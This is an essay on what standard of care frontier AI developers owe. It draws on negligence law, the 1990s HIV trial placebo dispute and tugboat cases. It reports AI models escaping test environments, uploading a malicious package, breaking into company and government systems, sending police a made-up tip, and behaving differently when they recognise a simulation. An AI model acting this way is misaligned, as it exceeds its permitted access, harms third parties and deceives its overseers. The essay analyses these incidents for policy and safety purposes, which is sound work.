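# The standard of care for AI developers: accepted practice and what precaution requires

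## What a standard of care is, and what AI developers do to keep models safe

A standard of care is the level of care expected of anyone whose conduct puts others at risk. The term comes from the law of negligence, where courts use it to decide whether a driver, a surgeon or a manufacturer was careful enough. It also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their models before release and add safeguards, but people disagree about how much testing and protection they owe to others.

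Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can operate a computer by itself. Its researchers know of a promising safety check that few companies run. They would give the model a hacking exercise and tell it which machines it may attack, but put the answer on none of them. The model could then succeed only by breaking into a machine outside the exercise, and the researchers would see whether it did so or gave up. The check would delay the release by two weeks, and nobody knows how well the result predicts what the model will do for ordinary customers. If the developer skips the check, has it been careless?

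The check is real, though the two weeks and the decision to skip it are invented. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had never run an exercise of this kind until 2026, when it added one to its pre-release testing after several of its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

### Negligence

A court could take up the question only after something went wrong. Suppose that, a month after the release, a customer gives the model a job it cannot finish by permitted means. The model breaks into the control system of a food warehouse. The cooling fails, the stock spoils, and the warehouse owner sues.

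American negligence law differs from state to state, but its basic outline is the same. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the owner has to show a duty, a breach of it, causation and an injury, and to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Duty is easy to show here, even though the owner never signed anything with the developer, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Injury is also easy to show, since spoiled food is damaged property. If the break-in had cost the owner only some lost sales, many courts would have dismissed the case.

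Causation is harder to prove. The owner must show that the food would not have spoiled but for the developer's carelessness, which means showing that the check would have exposed the model's tendency to trespass and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Anthropic's experience suggests that this leaves a lot of room for argument. In its new exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating in their written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found it hard to judge how worrying the lower figure was. A developer that had seen 30% might have stopped the release, or it might have recorded the result and gone ahead.

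The owner must also show that the injury was not too remote or unforeseeable. Choi argues that a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for the general kind of harm it should have foreseen, even if the company replies that the model chose to break in.

That leaves breach, the element to which the standard of care belongs. The usual test is reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the circumstances. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists the factors: how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be, and how heavy a burden the safeguard would have imposed. Two weeks is a light burden if the likely alternative is a string of break-ins, but a heavier one if twenty other promising checks would each take as long and most would find nothing.

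The company relies on what competent developers do and the owner on what they ought to do. "Standard of care" can mean either, and Choi's account supports each side in part. It helps the company because a reasonable AI developer has to know the techniques in common use but need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. But Choi's account also helps the owner, because following the industry's standards is no defence if the whole industry takes too little care.

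Nobody can say with confidence how a court would rule. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues knew of little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, but they thought developers could plausibly be held liable in three hypothetical cases. In the first, a model under test writes a computer worm that escapes the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals might use it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. The warehouse case is harder to decide than any of these, because its developer may have run every test that its competitors run and left out only an unusual one.

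### Fault, wrong and blame

Now suppose that the warehouse never lost its cooling. The developer made the same decision on the same evidence, but nobody has a negligence claim, because risky conduct that causes no injury is not negligence in law, however reprehensible. Choi's example is a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed the tort of negligence, though most people would still say the driver did something wrong.

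A court's finding on fault can differ from a moral judgment about whether the developer acted wrongly. The court's finding depends partly on luck, and on whether a victim can trace the damage to the developer's failure to take a precaution. The moral judgment depends on the developer's decision, given what it knew at the time or should have taken the trouble to find out. A developer that releases a dangerous model therefore has the same moral duty to justify that decision whether or not it escapes the consequences.

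Whether a developer deserves blame depends on what the people involved understood, what they were free to do and why they did it. Negligence law largely disregards these factors. It holds a newly licensed teenager to the same standard as a professional racing driver, and Choi expects it to hold hobbyists who build AI models to the same standard as paid experts. An engineer who had never heard of a widely used test could therefore fall below the legal standard but deserve little blame, particularly if managers had left no time to look for such tests.

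The developer in the example might also skip the check because it fears the result, since a bad score on file would help any future plaintiff prove that the company knew. An article summarised in The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog, describes this as a basic flaw in using liability to govern AI, because the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A developer that skips the check for this reason may improve its position in court, but it acts worse morally than one that skips it after honestly estimating that the two weeks were better used on something else.

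### The work under judgment

The hacking exercise is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do that a developer runs to inform a safety decision. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons, and testers try to find out whether a model has reached it. A weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Looking back in 2024 on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Whether a developer has taken care therefore depends on how well it runs a test as well as whether it runs one.

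Other evaluations test a model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users, sabotages work, cheats on its tasks or, as in the hacking exercise, causes damage to finish a job. Their results are harder to trust because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Anthropic's policy takes this possibility into account.

Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model once it exists. To prevent misuse, developers rely heavily on classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's 2024 plans made them part of a four-layer system. Access controls fit the protections to the user, fast classifiers filter conversations as they happen, slower ones examine the output more closely afterwards, and a response team patches newly found "jailbreaks", the tricks users devise to get round the other layers. Developers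 test such defences by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, and some pay outsiders to join in. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has built an automated attacker and met its goal of matching all the participants in its reward programme combined at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters.

None of this helps if someone steals the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Protecting them is mostly a matter of ordinary computer security, applied very strictly. Anthropic's plans included granting only temporary access, requiring approval from more than one person, and planting fake weights to reveal intruders.

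A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which evaluations, safeguards and decisions. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Later versions changed a good deal, and legislators have since drawn on such frameworks. A safety case is a more demanding document, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those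 industries.

The public sees much of this work through the system card, a report published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered the safety tests required by the company's framework, as well as tests of how the models responded to forbidden requests and how they behaved when operating a computer or writing code. It also included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models had harmful tendencies of their own. The developer writes the card, so readers learn about the checks that the company ran and chose to describe, and may not learn that a check was never run.

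### Who decides, and who bears the risk

The developer decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board have roles in the process. Under the framework that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a danger threshold. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

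OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also of November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine the company's models and monitoring with internal access: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to the engineers. Their job is to investigate and publish what they find.

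A developer that skips a check saves the two weeks, but most of the people who bear the risk are outside the company. The warehouse owner in the example did not choose the model, use it or profit from it. A lawsuit moves some of the cost back to the developer, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that it misses a lot. A victim of an AI-assisted theft may never learn that AI was involved. Harm to elections or to public information seldom involves physical injury or damaged property. And a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against the part of a catastrophe that exceeds its own worth.

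### Agents on real websites

Until recently the warehouse case would have sounded far-fetched. A model that only answers questions causes harm through the people who act on its answers. Frontier models now also work as agents, carrying out long series of actions on computers with little supervision. In 2026 some of those actions reached systems that the developers never meant the models to access.

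The incidents behind Anthropic's new exercise happened during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. This is a small version of the first case van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined two years before. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It also noted that the models had been running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

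Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes later, milder cases in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data, in some cases on websites of American government agencies. One model, asked to work through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but included nothing about submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police said it was "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to find and report the incident.

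Anthropic judged the practical effects of these later cases minimal, and the published accounts don't contradict that. The Trump administration still announced that AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In November, California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face over the summer. The state's attorney general counted that break-in among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

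Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This departs from common practice, because the public web-search tests that developers use to compare their models run on the live internet by default.

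## Two meanings of "standard of care": what is done and what ought to be done

Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access went beyond what developers usually do, but it may have been no more than the company owed. "Standard of care" can mean accepted practice, which is what competent developers usually do and what lawyers call custom, or required care, which is what developers ought to do whether or not anyone does it. People often don't distinguish the two in everyday use, which is mostly harmless because competent people usually do roughly what they should. The difference mattered a great deal in 1997, when medical researchers quarrelled over a group of trials meant to protect babies from HIV.

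### The zidovudine trials

A pregnant woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child before or during birth, or later by breastfeeding. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France tested the drug zidovudine (AZT) as a way to prevent this. Women took it by mouth five times a day, starting between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy, and intravenously during labour. Their babies then took it for six weeks. *Glimmer of Hope in the Fight to Reduce Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (Landers, 1994) reports that 8.3% of the treated group passed on the virus, against 25.5% of the placebo group, a reduction of about two-thirds. Doctors called the regimen the 076 Protocol, after the trial's number, and it became the recommended treatment in the United States that year.

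Most of the world's infected women could not get the treatment. It cost about $800 per mother, a hundred times the average health spending per head in the countries later chosen for trials, according to the philosopher Alex John London's *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* (2001). Many women also saw no clinician until late in pregnancy and gave birth outside any clinic, where nobody could set up a drip. The protocol ruled out breastfeeding, but where the water was unsafe, bottle-feeding could kill a baby too.

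The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore joined governments in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean to test shorter and cheaper courses. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* describes the trial in Bangkok. About half of the 397 women received a placebo. The others took the drug by mouth from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, and their babies received none. The course cost $50.

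The dispute began with the placebo. In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Angell (1997) argued that researchers may compare two treatments only if they have no good reason to think one is better, a state ethicists call equipoise. Doctors already knew that zidovudine worked, so in Angell's view the researchers were knowingly giving some women inferior treatment. Angell thought every woman in the control group should have received the best known treatment. She compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed 412 poor Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972, continuing even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had also argued that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway.

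Supporters of the new trials replied that no woman lost anything by joining. The AIDS researcher David Ho wrote in Time that "giving nothing is the current standard of care in Africa". Supporters also argued that a placebo group would give the fastest clear answer, and the Bangkok results support this. Transmission was 18.6% on placebo and 9.2% on zidovudine, so the short course halved the risk. An earlier study at the same hospitals had found a rate of 24.2% among untreated women, and CDC pointed out that a useless drug might have looked partly effective compared with that figure. But the clear answer depended on leaving some women untreated, and 35 children in the placebo group tested positive for HIV, compared with 17 in the zidovudine group.

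Peter Lurie, whose article with Sidney Wolfe had prompted Angell's editorial, wanted a different comparison. The University of Michigan's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism* reports that he thought the useful question was whether a shorter course would keep most or all of the 076 Protocol's effect, and that researchers should test the two against each other to find out.

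### Two questions, four readings

In *The ambiguity and the exigency* (2000), London had already shown that the two camps disagreed on two separate questions, which hardly anyone had told apart. The first is whether to look for the standard in the community that hosts the trial or in the world's leading medical centres. The second is whether the standard is de facto, meaning what clinicians actually do, or de jure, meaning what they ought to do given what is known about which treatments work. "De jure" literally means "by law", but London uses it for a moral and professional standard, which may or may not have a law behind it.

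| | De facto: what clinicians do | De jure: what informed experts judge they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Local | What patients in the host community would get without the trial: nothing | The best treatment that the host community's health system could deliver and keep delivering |
| Global | What patients at the leading centres get: the 076 Protocol | What experts at those centres judge best: the 076 Protocol |

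Ho and the other supporters relied on the local de facto reading. Angell relied on the global de jure reading, although her appeal to what doctors recommended in the United States could sound like a point about American habits. The global de facto reading leads to the same answer as Angell's but doesn't justify it. If all that matters is what doctors do, it is hard to see why doctors in Kampala should have to follow the habits of doctors in Boston. American practice matters only because it reflects expert judgment about what works, which is a de jure reason. The local de jure reading got almost no attention.

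### Why the popular readings fail

The local de facto reading is flawed because it sets the standard at whatever care people actually receive, even when they are neglected. Suppose a country's hospitals treat most people for some disease but turn away a despised minority. A researcher could give members of that minority a placebo and truthfully report that none of them lost anything. Yet the country already knows how to treat them and can afford to, so it has nothing to learn from the trial. Lurie and Wolfe feared this kind of abuse, and in Public Citizen's *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies* they warn that the poor state of health care in former colonies could become an excuse for studies that no sponsor could run at home.

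Their worry was realistic. In 2001 Discovery Laboratories proposed to test Surfaxin, a drug for premature babies with failing lungs, against a placebo in poor parts of Latin America. Hospitals in rich countries already used about half a dozen drugs of the same type. London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, recounts how Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration defended the plan on the grounds that the company would modernise the intensive care units, so even the roughly 325 dangerously ill newborns on placebo would be better off than if the trial went elsewhere. That may well have been true, and on the local de facto reading it would be enough to justify the placebo. But the company meant to sell the drug mainly in rich countries, and Surfaxin had no particular advantage for poor ones, so the lack of treatment in Latin America was simply convenient for the company.

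Angell's reading fails for a less obvious reason, which is that it rules out the very trial that Lurie and Angell wanted. If researchers may not give a woman a placebo because the 076 Protocol is better, they may not give her the short course either, because nearly everyone expected the 076 Protocol to beat that too. London puts the point as a dilemma. If researchers think a cheap treatment may be as good as the best one, they can test it in a rich country and need not burden a poor one. If they think it is probably worse, they may not test it anywhere, and a poor country has to wait until the best treatment becomes cheap or the country becomes rich.

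Edward Mbidde, who chaired the AIDS research committee of the Uganda Cancer Institute, protested that Ugandans were running these studies for the good of Ugandans. Carel IJsselmuiden answered that Americans had run the Tuskegee study on Americans. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that shared nationality makes a study acceptable, but it doesn't answer Mbidde's main complaint, because Angell's principle would still stop Uganda's own doctors from looking for a treatment that Uganda could use. The search was worthwhile, given the results of a later trial in Uganda. According to a 2026 review, *Optimizing Identification and Care of Pregnant/Breastfeeding Women Living With HIV*, a single dose of another drug, nevirapine, for the mother and one for the baby cut transmission by 47% in that trial.

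London also doubts that a global de jure standard makes sense. If "best" means the best that medicine could achieve with unlimited resources, no hospital provides it or has a duty to, because no country should spend everything it has on one disease. If "best" allows for limited resources, then the 076 Protocol is only what rich countries owe their own patients, and someone still has to explain why it should bind countries with different means.

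### The best that a community can attain and sustain

London defends the local de jure reading, under which trial participants should get at least what conscientious, informed experts judge to be the most effective treatment that is attainable and sustainable in the health system that will use it. Experts often disagree, so London asks only that the treatment be no worse than the options a reasonable minority of them regard as best. Researchers may give more, but they have no strict duty to.

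The same standard can lead to different trials in different countries. London would allow researchers to test the short course against a placebo in a country that could not sustain the 076 Protocol even with a fairer share of the world's resources, had no other effective treatment within reach, and was ready to adopt the short course if it worked. In a country with better clinics that could provide the 076 Protocol before long, researchers would have to test the short course against that protocol.

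A new trial result can also immediately change what researchers owe participants. When the Bangkok result came in, the CDC stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a similar trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered the short course to every participant. Ordinary practice in Côte d'Ivoire can hardly have changed by then, but the $50 treatment had just become the best proven one within the country's reach, so on London's view a placebo was no longer good enough.

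The word "attainable" is hard to define. London accepts that what a poor country can attain depends on what share of the world's resources it can rightly claim, and theories of global justice disagree about that. The lecturer in NIH's *International Research Ethics*, a 2019 course, adopted London's standard as the default but said that judgments about it depend heavily on context and are open to reasonable disagreement. In the 2023 version of the course, the main criticism of the standard is that it is hard to define. That criticism is fair, but the local de facto reading is easier to apply only because it leaves out the question of what patients are entitled to.

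### The same questions for AI developers

London wrote about clinical trials, and the application to AI is not London's. But anyone who asks whether a developer was careful enough has to answer the same two questions. Instead of the host community and the leading medical centres, they can look to at least three places: the company itself, the leading AI companies, and other industries that handle grave risks.

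| Where to look | What is done | What ought to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The checks it normally runs | The best checks that informed experts think it could run and keep running |
| The leading AI companies | The checks that most of them run | The checks that experts think any company of this kind should run |
| Other high-risk industries | The safety routines of aviation or nuclear power | The proof of safety that experts think any comparably dangerous technology needs |

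Judged by its own habits, the developer that skips the unusual hacking exercise to save two weeks has done nothing wrong, since it has never run the exercise. A company that never tested anything would also pass, so this reading is as empty as the local de facto one.

The habits of the leading companies are a better guide, because a check rarely becomes common unless several companies have found it worth the trouble. But by this standard the developer is still not at fault, because few companies run the exercise. It would not be at fault even if every company had skipped the exercise for fear of what it might reveal. Since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, American judges have accepted that a whole industry can be careless.

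Aviation and nuclear power have much stricter standards. Companies in those industries use safety cases, and an AI developer that had to write one would need far more than a single exercise. But their routines might not work as well for AI, just as the 076 Protocol might not have worked as well in a place without clean water or early prenatal care. Aircraft engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, while AI developers have no such record for simulated break-ins. The routines rest on the principle that whoever operates a dangerous system should have to show that it is safe. That principle is easier to apply to AI than the routines are, but it is a claim about what ought to be done and needs its own argument.

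The right-hand column depends on expert judgment, not on a count of companies. The developer clearly can run the exercise, which needs two weeks and a simulated network. It is less clear whether it should run this one ahead of all the other checks competing for the same time, and honest experts could disagree. If London's allowance for a reasonable minority carries over, the developer could skip the exercise when a respectable minority of experts thinks its other tests cover the same danger equally well, but not merely because the exercise is unusual. The incidents of 2026 have also made skipping it harder to justify, because a developer that relies on checks like Anthropic's earlier ones now needs some reason to think its own would give more warning.

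### When the obstacle is competition

The developer may reply that a two-week delay is not attainable because a rival will release first. In the zidovudine dispute, "not attainable" meant that a poor country's health ministry could not provide the 076 Protocol to every infected woman just by deciding to, and any money it spent trying would have come out of other patients' care. A frontier developer can choose to wait two weeks, though it would lose some revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. A court or an ethicist can weigh those losses against the risk, but they do not make the check unattainable.

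"Sustainable" fits the developer's complaint a little better. A company can bear a two-week delay for one check, but twenty such checks in a row would put it about nine months behind, and it might lose the customers whose money pays for its safety work. The parallel with medicine is still loose, because London ties sustainability to a just use of resources. The 076 Protocol was unsustainable where paying for it would have deprived other people of care they had a right to, and investors have no comparable right to see their company beat its competitors.

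Competition also differs from poverty in that the companies impose it on one another. London argues that prejudice and neglect should not set the baseline for medical care, because a community could end them with the means it already has. Developers could likewise remove much of the competitive pressure if they all adopted the exercise, since none would then fall behind by waiting. Whether a check is attainable can therefore depend on whether one company does it alone, at a disadvantage, or the leading companies do it together.

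No single company can bring that about. In *Standard of Care, Institutional Obligations, and Distributive Justice*, MacKay describes a researcher in a similar position. A corrupt government fails to provide an effective vaccine against rotavirus, which kills one child in every 150 in the country, and a public researcher wants to test a cheaper, weaker vaccine against a placebo. MacKay holds that the state wrongs the participants but denies that the researcher must therefore give up the trial. A developer might claim that it too is doing its best under constraints that others created, but every frontier developer adds to the pressure it complains of, while the researcher had no part in the corruption.

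A deeper difference between the two fields is that the zidovudine researchers had to decide how much to help women whose babies were already in danger, while an AI developer decides whether to create a danger. Poverty can excuse people from giving help they cannot afford, but it is a much weaker excuse for putting a stranger at risk, particularly when the company could avoid the harm by holding the model back. Some people object that if a careful company holds back, careless ones will just go ahead in its place. If they are right, the developer may have a weaker obligation, but it is just as able to run the check.

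Being a private company does not excuse the developer either. MacKay argues that researchers at for-profit companies do not share the state's duty to provide citizens with health care, but accepts that they still have natural duties, which people have simply as persons. These surely include a duty not to endanger strangers.

### Best practice, state of the art and other neighbours

People who argue about AI safety often treat other phrases, such as "best practice", as synonyms for "standard of care". "Best practice" usually means the method that practitioners recommend to one another. It tends to be more demanding than ordinary practice, and a company can fall short of it without being careless, just as a surgeon can be competent without operating as well as the one who wrote the textbook. If other developers began recommending Anthropic's hacking exercise, it could become best practice while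 most of them still skipped it. The warehouse owner could then cite their recommendations in court, but would still have to show that a careful company would have followed them.

"State of the art" refers to the most advanced methods available at the time. For now, the exercise is state of the art. As a legal standard, state of the art requires more than reasonable care as Choi describes it. It can also require too little. If even the most advanced tests cannot show whether a model will break into other people's machines, a developer can meet the standard by running them all and still not know whether the model is safe to release.

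The legal minimum is what specific rules require. The Trump administration's notification rule, for example, applies only after a break-in and would not require the developer to run the exercise beforehand. A company can follow every such rule and still lose a negligence case, because reasonable care is itself a legal duty and no checklist covers everything it requires. Morally required care can go further still, since it also covers harms for which nobody can sue.

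Supererogation means doing more than duty requires. If the developer ran the exercise, got a clean result, and then paid outsiders to repeat it in five more settings although no expert expected them to learn anything new, the repeats would be supererogatory. Running the exercise once looks generous compared with what most companies do, but if informed experts think it unsafe to release the model without this exercise or an equally good one, the developer is only doing its duty by running it. Similarly, after the break-ins and the slow discovery of the false police tip, Anthropic's decision to cut off its models' live internet access until the monitoring works looks more like a duty than a favour.

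## Why common practice is evidence of care but not its measure

American law worked out how accepted practice relates to required care long before AI models existed. One of the clearest statements comes from a case about a railway accident. In February 1899, at Big Sandy, Texas, a conductor told a brakeman named Behymer to climb onto some freight cars and release the brakes. Everyone there knew that ice covered the roofs. The engine picked up the cars, pulled them to the main track and stopped suddenly. The jolt threw Behymer off balance, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars.

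In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903), the railway wanted its liability to depend on whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. The trial judge instead asked the jury whether the crew had taken the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take, and the Supreme Court approved that test. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called it a commonplace of the law that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence fixes what ought to be done, whether or not people usually comply.

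Holmes accepted that freight trains normally bump and jerk, and that ordinarily nobody can complain of it. But a crew can stop gently when it needs to, and a jury could find that it needed to with a man on an icy roof. A practice that is sensible in the conditions where it developed can be careless in others. AI developers commonly turn off a model's safeguards against hacking while they test how well it can hack, which is reasonable if the test network is sealed. In Anthropic's tests, the network was connected to the internet. Unlike the train crew, who knew about the ice, Anthropic didn't know about the connection, so if it was careless, it was in failing to check.

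New York's highest court explained why custom counts as evidence in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. A bathtub door made of ordinary glass had shattered and badly cut a tenant. The landlord's own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965 landlords who replaced such doors had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The court reasoned that a common practice reflects the judgment and experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives everyone else in the business a chance to learn about it. The practice need not be universal. But customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so the jury still has to decide whether a custom is reasonable.

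The court also approved the trial judge's warning that one other landlord's safer practice does not establish a standard. So the owner of the spoiled food would not strengthen their case much just by pointing out that Anthropic runs the hacking exercise.

### The tugs without radios

The most famous application of Holmes's rule is Learned Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, left Virginia for the north, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day they ran into a gale off Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on the 10th, after their crews had got off.

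Four other tugs with similar tows had turned into the breakwater on the 8th. Three of their captains testified that they had heard weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day, and that evening's forecast predicted strong winds. The Hooper and the Montrose had radios too, but these belonged to the captains and did not work properly. The Montrose's captain, whose radio was homemade, admitted that he would certainly have gone into the breakwater if he had heard the reports.

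The owner of the tugs denied any duty to carry a radio. Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, accepted that tug companies did not generally supply them. According to his opinion, which is also in the Open Casebook collection, "one line alone did it" and the rest relied on their crews. He still held the owner liable, because a radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. A tug with heavy barges strung out half a mile behind it could not manoeuvre easily, and its captain had no other way to learn of a coming storm. Hand conceded that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available ...", and so "courts must in the end say what is required".

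The tug owner had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss because the barges were in poor condition. One had been taking in a foot or more of water a day before it left port, and an expert for the barge owner's side thought five inches made a barge unfit for sea.

### How common the radios were

Hand wrote that there was no custom about radios in either direction, because some tugs had them and some did not. A court could therefore say that the companies that thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". This ground is narrower and less often quoted than the one lawyers remember, on which the court condemned an entire industry.

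The trial judge had described the industry differently. Coxe (1931), in *The T.J. Hooper*, relied on the captain of one of the sheltering tugs, who testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. Coxe found that the use of radios amounted "almost to a universal practice" and concluded that the owner had a duty to supply working radios. The owner therefore lost at trial for falling below the custom of the trade, and lost again on appeal even though Hand thought there was no such custom. The legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, challenged the usual history of the case, and the trial record gives good reason to doubt that the case shows a court overruling a settled practice.

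The two judges disagreed in large part because Coxe counted tugs that had a radio on board, while Hand counted companies that supplied one. Neither count is very reliable. The 90% figure was one captain's estimate, and Coxe's opinion is inconsistent about whether that captain's own radio belonged to him or to his employer. A count of tugs with radios on board would also have included the Hooper and the Montrose, whose sets were useless.

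Counting AI developers' safety tests is also an incomplete measure of their care. A survey might find that every frontier developer tests its models for hacking, even though hardly any check whether a model will break out of the test environment. A developer can also list a test but run it badly, as Anthropic did with some of its early evaluations.

Holmes's rule has support outside *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1843 an American judge held the owners of a schooner liable because they had left nobody on board and it broke loose in a gale, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom in that harbour. *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law* (Kelley, 2001) reports that Hand cited this case. But *The T.J. Hooper* is less helpful than its reputation suggests to someone who sues a developer for omitting a check that almost nobody runs, because the tug owner had fallen behind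 many of its competitors. Courts have also tended to defer more to the customs of established professions, especially medicine.

### When custom deserves trust

Epstein thinks courts should often defer to custom, and he still defended this view across much of tort and contract law in a later essay, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* (2008). The argument is that custom draws on the experience of many people who have had to make a business work, whereas a judge sees one accident, after it has happened. Custom is most reliable where the parties deal with each other repeatedly and where the people who choose the precautions bear both the cost of taking them and the harm from omitting them.

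Towing came fairly close to this. The barge owner hired the tugs under contract, and the coal owners had contracts with the barge owner. Any of them could have asked about radios, paid more for a tug that had one, or taken their business elsewhere. The tug owner also risked its own vessels in the same weather. If everyone involved had knowingly decided to do without radios, a judge would have had some reason to hesitate before overruling them.

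Some of an AI developer's customers are in a similar position. A company that uses a model every day can complain when it deletes a file, negotiate better terms or switch to a competitor. Common practice may be a tolerable guide to the care the developer owes such a customer. But the warehouse owner had no chance to bargain. A developer that delays a release bears the whole cost, while strangers get much of the benefit, so developers will tend to settle on too few precautions even if all of them are honest and competent.

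Frontier developers also have less experience to pool than tug operators did. There were many tugs on the coast, and their captains had all met bad weather, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and they replace them within months. A test that worked on one model may fail on the next because the newer model can distinguish the simulation from real use. Common practice in blocking jailbreaks probably contains some knowledge, because jailbreaks happen often enough for developers to learn from them, but common practice in preventing a catastrophe that has never happened contains much less. Safety glass had about two decades to become customary before the accident in *Trimarco*, but a developer may have retired a model before the industry agrees on how to test it, so there may be no common practice to consult.

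Rothman (2007), in *The Questionable Use of Custom in Intellectual Property*, raises similar doubts about custom in copyright, where the parties often have unequal power and seldom deal with each other twice. Rothman adds that people adopt many customs simply to stay out of court. Television producers, for example, usually pay for the artwork that appears on their sets, even when the law might let them use it free. When one comedy showed an artist's poster in the background for less than thirty seconds without permission, an appeals court rejected the producers' fair use defence, partly because they had not followed this custom, so a practice that began as a way to avoid lawsuits helped decide what the law required.

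Fear of lawsuits could distort AI developers' customs by leading them to produce paperwork that protects nobody or to avoid tests whose results a plaintiff could use. Replying to Epstein, Rothman would let a custom help decide what is fair only if, among other things, it was developed in a representative way, was meant as an ideal rather than a way to avoid litigation, and was applied to parties who were represented when it was developed. By that standard, developers could not use their own custom against the warehouse owner, since nobody represents warehouse owners when AI companies choose their tests.

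These doubts make common practice better evidence against a developer than for one. If nearly all companies run a check even though skipping it would save them money, the check is probably worth its cost, and a company that leaves it out needs a strong justification. But companies may also nearly all skip a check because other people would bear most of the harm.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), whose facts Kelley sets out, Hand later tried to express reasonable care without relying on custom. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's deckhand and a harbour master had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a Navy tanker, which punctured its hull below the waterline, and it sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, was not on board. Hand concluded that a bargee on board could not have stopped the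 barge from breaking loose, but would have noticed the hole and fetched help in time to save the cargo. The barge owner therefore had to share in the losses from the sinking but not those from the collision.

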